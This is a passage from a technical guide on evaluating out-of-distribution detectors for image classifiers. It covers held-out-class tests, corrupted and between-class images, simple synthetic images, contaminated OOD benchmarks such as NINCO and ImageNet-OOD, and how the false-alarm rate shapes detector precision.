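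*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which does not depend on α. Suppose half the familiar images are cats and half are trucks, and a network gives dogs the same features as cats and buses the same features as trucks. A score that ranks everything cat-like as unusual has an AUROC of 75% on dogs, and the opposite score has 75% on buses, but the training images give no basis for choosing between them. On an equal mix of dogs and buses, every score gets 50%, because the OOD features have the same distribution as the familiar ones.

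These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every OOD distribution, but a detector can still do well on the OOD images it receives in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that even a weaker, "non-uniform" kind of learnability can fail when the supports are disjoint. A designer therefore has to test which kinds of OOD image a particular detector can handle.

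### A test for each assumption

Each of the following tests breaks one assumption and leaves the others alone as far as possible.

| Test | Assumption it breaks | Error that should rise | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out known classes | Unfamiliar images lie off the familiar surface | Missed OOD images | FPR95 for each held-out class |
| Add images that fall between classes | Low-density gaps separate the classes | Missed OOD images if the detector has bridged the gap, false alarms if familiar images lie there | FPR95 on unfamiliar in-between images, and the share of ambiguous familiar images rejected |
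| Add noise, blur or new lighting | Familiar objects stay on the familiar surface | False alarms | Share of altered familiar images rejected, compared with 5% of unaltered ones |
| Mix very simple and very detailed images | Familiar images have similar dimension and density | Missed simple images, and false alarms on detailed ones | Both error rates, by compressed file size |

The designer should set the threshold once, on unaltered held-out images, and keep it for all four tests. Resetting it on blurred images would force the false-alarm rate back to 5%, and the damage from blurring would show up as missed OOD images instead.

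### Holding out known classes

This test requires training the classifier and the detector again without the held-out classes, since features learned from those classes would make them easier to recognise. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, ran it on a small network trained on the digits 0 to 5. A counterfactual is a nearby point that the classifier labels differently. For each of the other classes, their detector finds a counterfactual to the image's features z, and it scores the image by

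$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{y\neq f(x)}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{CF}(z,y)-z\rVert}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

where C is the number of classes, f(x) the predicted class and μ the mean of the training features. A low score counts as unusual, on the assumption that unfamiliar images fall near the boundaries between classes.

The network classified 98% of the known digits correctly. With 6 to 9 as the OOD digits, the detector had an AUROC of 89.20%, but its FPR95 was 44.26%, so it accepted nearly half of the unseen digits as known. In one case the network classified an 8 as a 3, although the 8's features were closer to those of a training 2 than to those of any 3.

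Results on other data sets would not have predicted this. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a version of the same detector missed only 0.04% of house numbers. With ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, its FPR95 ranged from 1.55% on OpenImage-O to 73.61% on SSB-hard. Vernekar and colleagues' detector also did worst on held-out digits.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference when they compared about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. With ImageNet as the familiar data, scoring images by their highest class probability gave an AUROC of 85.2% on far-OOD images and 76.0% on near-OOD ones. ASH, which alters the network's activations before scoring, raised the far-OOD figure to 95.7% but the near-OOD figure only to 78.2%. They also point out that holding out classes from one data set, which keeps other differences small, leaves few classes on either side. Repeating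 the test with several different splits partly makes up for this.

### Images between classes

A generator that learns several classes from a connected source has to produce some of these images, so it can supply them for the test. The designer can decode points along the line between the code of a 2 and the code of an 8, and keep the images that people cannot read as either digit. Images decoded from the line between the codes of two different 2s serve as a control. If the detector rejects them even though they are readable 2s, it is probably responding to the generator's blur.

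An autoencoder is likely to miss images that fall between classes, while a classifier trained on generated outliers may also reject genuine examples of messy handwriting. The test therefore needs a second set of images, which are in-distribution but hard for people to label.

Unfamiliar objects can also consist of familiar parts. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cup that is mistaken for a basket because its parts individually resemble those of a basket. A detector that scores small patches separately cannot detect that the parts fit together differently. Their detector scores each part's appearance, then separately checks whether the parts are arranged as they are in familiar objects. If the known classes share parts such as handles, wheels or lids, the test set should include unfamiliar objects made of similar parts.

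### Changed conditions without a change of class

The common benchmarks have ready-made sets of altered images. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. *TASTE* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, which has 19 kinds. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the strongest level of corruption to both familiar and OOD images, which shows whether a detector can still separate them when both are damaged. For a designer's own data, changing a single property gives the clearest result. For example, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* uses copies of OOD images that differ only in the colour of an artefact.

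Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compared such changes with new classes. The table gives their AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In every column, the OOD images are ordinary photographs of new classes, and only the familiar images change.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Changed style | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
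| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

ViM scored a sketch of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class about 68% of the time. No threshold on such a score can accept most of the sketches and still reject most of the photographs of new classes.

Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors pick out sketches, a drastic change of style, more readily than new classes only because sketches lie further from the training images. They grouped images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network trained on a different collection. At the same distance, the energy, ViM and ReAct detectors (ReAct clips large activations) still picked out changes of style more readily than new classes.

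A small change to an image can make a detector rank it as much less familiar. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%. ViM ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%.

Yang and colleagues also computed the scores on networks with random weights. These networks have not learned from any images, so the AUROC should be about 50%, and it was for new classes. But blurred images scored as unusual and noisy ones as familiar. A designer can repeat this check without training a network. If an untrained network separates two sets of images, part of the trained detector's success on them may come from differences in sharpness or noise.

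Whether rejecting a blurred dog is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Zhang and colleagues count it as one, because the classifier should still recognise a dog. The monitor in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) is meant to flag such images. A third option is to define OOD as whatever the classifier gets wrong. Under that definition, the highest class probability beat the other eight scores in all of Yang and colleagues' experiments. Flagging an atypical 5 that Stoica and colleagues' network classified as a 0 would be a false alarm if the goal were to find new classes, but useful if it were to catch errors.

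The designer should decide this before testing, since a single score cannot serve all three purposes. Jaziri and colleagues add that the right response also depends on the case. A system might clean up or discard a corrupted image, but keep an image of a new class for retraining.

### Very simple and very detailed images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, made 17 sets of 400 simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones like those a covered lens or failed camera can produce. They suggest that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and that the number of failures be reported separately, because an average over many kinds of image would hide them.

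The Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it and ViM each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, although they were among the best methods on natural photographs. On one pretrained network, ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the highest class probability rejected them all. On a pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance rejected all of these images. The result therefore depends on both the score and the network, and each combination has to be tested.

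For the most detailed images, the likely error is a false alarm. The file-size check for reconstruction scores also works here if the designer sorts the familiar images by file size and compares rejection rates across fifths. An overall rate of 5% could consist of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% in the plainer fifths and 15% in the most detailed one. Lowering the threshold for all images would not fix this imbalance.

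### Known classes in OOD test sets

All these measurements assume that the OOD images show none of the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each OOD set commonly used with ImageNet and found that many showed an ImageNet class.

| OOD test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
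| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some images in out-of-distribution test sets belong to a category that matches a known class, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others contain a known object by accident, such as a plate in a photo of a table knife. ImageNet's labels are ambiguous, which makes both problems harder to avoid.

If a share c of the test images is familiar, and the detector accepts a share a of those and a share f of the true OOD images, the measured rate is

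$$\mathrm{FPR}=c\,a+(1-c)\,f$$

With c at 59.5%, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would appear to miss 57% of the OOD images. The error can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose the first accepts 95% of the familiar images and 10% of the true OOD images. The second overlooks objects in the background, and accepts 60% of the familiar images and 30% of the true OOD images. Their measured miss rates would be 61% and 48%, so the second would seem better although it misses three times as many true OOD images.

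Bitterwolf and colleagues observed this with real networks. A vision transformer correctly recognised oranges behind a flying fox, an animal outside the known classes, and the evaluation counted that as a miss. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" for the same image with low confidence, and the evaluation counted that as a correct rejection. Contamination may also partly explain Stoica and colleagues' 73.61% on SSB-hard, though probably less than the table suggests, because their network's known classes included only 200 of the 1,000.

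To build a clean dataset called NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues first chose categories that no reasonable reading of an ImageNet label could cover. They left out the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because the ImageNet class "orangutan" could include it, even though the Latin name in the label refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and removed any image that showed, or might have shown, an object from those classes. NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes.

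Separate results for each class show where a detector is weak. The best combination of network and score tested still accepted 98% of images of Galápagos fur seals, which it usually classified as sea lions, and 84% of images of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K so that the new classes would come from the same source as the known ones. They removed the 1,000 known classes and all categories broader or narrower than these, then all living things, whose categories overlap confusingly. They also removed classes too close to a known one to count clearly as new. After 20 hours of choosing classes by eye and a six-hour final review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

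On ImageNet-OOD, newer scores lost most of their advantage over the highest class probability. ViM's advantage in AUROC was 4.3 points on OpenImage-O and zero on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer scores gained as much as one point. However, the cleaning left ImageNet-OOD without animals or anything close to a known class, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector would notice a new breed of dog. NINCO, which consists largely of plant and animal species, is better for that.

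Inspecting 400 images from a private test set takes an afternoon and gives an estimate of c. If c is more than a few per cent, the designer should clean the set before comparing detectors.

### How many alarms are right

In the earlier example of 100 OOD images among 10,000, any detector whose threshold accepts 95% of familiar images raises 495 false alarms. Vernekar and colleagues' detector had an FPR95 of 23% on held-out digits. At that rate, it would catch 77 of the OOD images, so 77 of its 572 alarms, or 13%, would be correct. Its FPR95 on letters was 1.6%. At that rate, it would catch 98 OOD images, but still only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Even a detector that caught all 100 would stay at 17%, because the false alarms would remain.

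In general, if a share π of the images is OOD, and the detector misses a share f of those and rejects a share r of the familiar images, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f)+(1-\pi)\,r}$$

When OOD images are rare, r matters far more than f. If the threshold accepts 99.9% of familiar images, there are only about 10 false alarms, and a detector that still catches 40 of the 100 OOD images is right in 80% of its alarms. FPR95 does not measure how many OOD images a detector catches at that threshold, so the designer has to measure it there.

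The 5% false alarm rate also holds only while conditions stay the same. If 1,000 of the familiar images are blurred and the detector rejects 40% of them, false alarms rise from 495 to 845. With 77 OOD images caught, only 8% of the alarms are correct.
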